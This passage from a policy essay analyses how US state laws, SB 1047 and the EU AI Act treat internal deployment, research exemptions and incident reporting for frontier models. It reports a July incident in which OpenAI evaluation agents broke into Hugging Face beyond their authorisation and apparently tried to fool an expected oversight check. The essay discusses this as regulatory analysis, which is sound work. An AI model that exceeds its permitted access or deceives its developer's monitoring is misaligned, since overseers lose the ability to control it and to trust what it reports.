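Under Stix and colleagues' definition, access exclusively within the company is enough for internal deployment, so a researcher's probing counts. Strictly, though, the deployment is the decision to make the model available, so later experiments don't deploy it again. Pistillo quotes another definition, by Acharya and Delaney, that allows for "a few external experts", so it can include models that outside auditors have seen.

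Such broad definitions work well for describing what happens inside companies, but if they determined when a safety test was required, a developer would have to finish testing the model before giving anyone access to test it.

In its January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR argued against treating release as the threshold. Testing just before release suits a product such as a car, which mainly endangers people once they start using it. A powerful AI model can do harm earlier, because thieves might steal it, staff might misuse it, or the model might pursue goals that nobody intended. METR therefore wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities earlier and to have rules for internal use. The break-in at Hugging Face supports METR's worry about unintended goals.

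*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says METR has also argued for reports at regular intervals instead of before each release. Regular reports would give companies less reason to rush an assessment to meet a launch date.

Anthropic reported that it reviewed Claude Mythos Preview at an earlier stage, before opening the model to wide internal use. This line separates testing by a few people from use by many. It avoids the circular rule that Stix and colleagues' definition would create, because reviewers can run the model before the company decides who else may use it. But it would not have helped with OpenAI's research model, which only a few staff ever used. A model can also run as thousands of agents without having enough human users to trigger this kind of review.

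### Three people and one model

Suppose a large developer has an unreleased general-purpose frontier model. An employee patches its activations to see whether it represents deception. An outside auditor questions it in a chat window to test for dangerous abilities. A team of programmers uses it to write and run code for the company's own training software. The table covers each use separately, as if all the state duties were already in force and SB 1047 had become law.

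| Rule | Employee patches activations | Outside auditor queries the model | Staff use it to write code |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Deploy" in California, New York and Illinois | No, there is no third party | No, the main purpose is evaluation | No, there is no third party |
| State duty to review risks before extensive internal use | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, if the use is "extensive" |
| New York and Illinois filing duty | Yes, if the model runs there | Yes, if the model runs there | Yes, if the model runs there |
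| SB 1047's use clause | No, if the only purpose is evaluation | No, if the only purpose is evaluation | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Pistillo's reading | No | No | Yes, if staff use it in the EU |
| EU AI Act, opposing reading | No | No | No, until the model is on the market |
| Internal deployment, Stix and colleagues | Yes | No, the auditor is an outsider | Yes |
| Internal deployment, Charnock and colleagues | No, the model is a test subject | No, the model is a test subject | Yes |
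| Anthropic's review before wide internal use | No | No | Yes, if the use is wide |
| OpenAI's monitoring rule | No, the model has no tools | No, unless the auditor gives it tools | Yes, for its strongest class of models |

The employee in the table is studying the model. Some of the answers would change if the employee were instead searching the model's activations for new chemistry. SB 1047's use clause would apply, because that search is not an evaluation of the model. The search would still not count as deployment under the state laws.

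European law is less clear here because Article 2(8) protects research "regarding" AI systems or models, and research on chemistry may not qualify. If the company built the model to be read in this way, reading it is the model's intended purpose, and on Pistillo's interpretation the company may have put it into service. The company would then need the exemption in Article 2(6), which requires that scientific research be the model's only purpose. A company can therefore rely less on exemptions for testing as it carries out the microscope proposal more fully.

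Whether an auditor's access counts as deployment also depends on a rule's wording. Kwon and Casper describe a federal bill introduced in 2025 that would define deployment as releasing a model or giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer". Under that definition, an auditor's access might count as deployment if they worked from home but not if they asked the same questions at the company's office. That test has more to do with theft of the model than with what the auditor might learn from it or be persuaded of.

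### Why OpenAI may not have had to report the break-in

The three state laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term in the same way. Only California's was in force in July 2026. Its reporting duty covers any frontier model, deployed or not, and the state's reporting form must include whether an incident involved internal use. So running only a test did not by itself exempt OpenAI from reporting the break-in at Hugging Face.

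Arnold and Llerena explain why the Hugging Face incident arguably wasn't a critical safety incident anyway. Of the four kinds, one covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights and another covers loss of control of a model, but both require that someone be killed or injured. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Nobody was hurt in this incident, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

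The remaining kind requires no harm but has several conditions. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered each condition in turn:

- Deception was uncertain. The agents had bypassed restrictions, but they might simply have used every means available to solve their tasks, and nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether they had tried to hide it.
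- The condition about evaluations was arguably met. OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking ability in a controlled setting, not deception or an attack on a real company.
- Increased catastrophic risk was the hardest to show, because the limited damage was a long way from the mass injury or destruction that the law describes.

California's law excludes only evaluations designed to produce the deceptive behaviour in question. KQED's article goes further than the text by stating flatly that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's more cautious reading seems better.

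They were also writing in July, before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their full accounts. Those accounts strengthen the case for deception, since the agents were mostly trying to fool a check they expected OpenAI to run. The check didn't exist, but the definition arguably depends on what the deceptive techniques were for, not on whether they worked. It remains doubtful whether the condition about catastrophic risk was met. One could argue that hundreds of agents carrying out an unauthorised cyberattack demonstrate such a risk, but a company's lawyers could argue the opposite just as easily.

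SB 1047 would probably have made reporting harder to avoid. Its definition of a safety incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and a critical failure of technical controls. The definition had no exception for evaluations. The incident would still have had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, but nobody would have had to show deception.

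Even a compulsory report under SB 53 might have given officials little information. The developer has 15 days to report the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. OpenAI's voluntary account in August contained far more than that. The public can't obtain an SB 53 report through a records request.

Arnold and Llerena want the duty to report an incident to depend on what officials would learn from it. A company would report events that were unexpected, that revealed advanced abilities in areas such as hacking or biology, or that exposed a security failure. Companies could report less urgent events periodically, and agencies could ask for more detail. They also warn that a duty to report the results of risk assessments gives companies a reason to do fewer or less thorough assessments, unless the law also sets a minimum standard. The quarterly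 summaries could create the same incentive, because companies have to summarise only the assessments they make.

### When an experiment becomes ordinary work

A company can also move from studying a model to using it without noticing, and without ever deciding to deploy it. Suppose an interpretability team runs an unreleased model on Monday to record its activations. On Wednesday, the team asks the model to interpret some of its features. By Friday the model is writing the scripts that analyse the activations, and a month later the team can't work without it.

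Kwon and Casper identify this as a gap in the laws of both the EU and the American states. A system that speeds up the development of its successor is classed as research on the company's organisation chart, but the company also relies on its work. The state laws' threshold of "extensive" internal use doesn't resolve this, because the laws don't specify whether to measure use by time, volume, how closely the model is connected to the company's other systems, or how much staff rely on the results. In the example, the team may have used the model most heavily on Monday, when it was only recording activations.

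There is a good case for exempting research from some of these duties. Regulators want developers to test models before deploying them, and they can't insist on this if testing counts as deployment. A rule without exemptions would hurt outside auditors most. If a developer had to publish a full transparency report before an auditor could begin, it would have a reason to bring in auditors late or not at all. Kwon and Casper also warn that too narrow an exemption could discourage useful experiments. Much interpretability research carries little of the risk these laws address, so heavy paperwork for it would add very little safety.

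The first argument for narrowing the exemptions is that it is easy to call something research. California's exclusion depends on the "primary" purpose of access, so it can apply even when access also serves other purposes. For example, a developer could give a drug company an unreleased model to evaluate on real chemistry problems, and the drug company could keep the answers. Of the research done inside developers, Pistillo is most concerned about the use of models to design and train more capable ones. An exemption for all research and development would include that use.

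The July incident is another reason not to base an exemption on purpose, since it happened during an evaluation with the safety filters turned off. Such an exemption would treat OpenAI's ExploitGym agents the same as a recorded forward pass, because both are ways of studying a model.

Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a system does, whatever the company calls it. The duties could apply if the company relies on a system for important work, if the system can reach sensitive infrastructure, or if it runs with reduced safeguards. The July agents would have met at least the last condition. But a forward pass with no content filter would meet it too, so this condition would need to be limited to models whose outputs reach a person or a program that acts on them. Regulators would also have to trust companies' own descriptions of their systems.

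Their alternative is to limit the total computing power a company spends on running a model, which regulators could verify more easily. This would suit interpretability research poorly, since a patching experiment can take 400,000 forward passes and produce only a set of maps. A limit low enough to stop a small group of dangerous agents could stop such an experiment first.

Lawmakers could instead exempt research from some duties but not others. A duty to assess a model or publish a report before anyone runs it can delay research, so an exemption for low-risk study makes sense there. A duty to report an accident doesn't delay experiments, because it applies only once something has gone wrong. If a model ends up in another company's systems during an evaluation, there is little reason to exempt the evaluation from that duty, even if it was designed to make the model deceive its developer.
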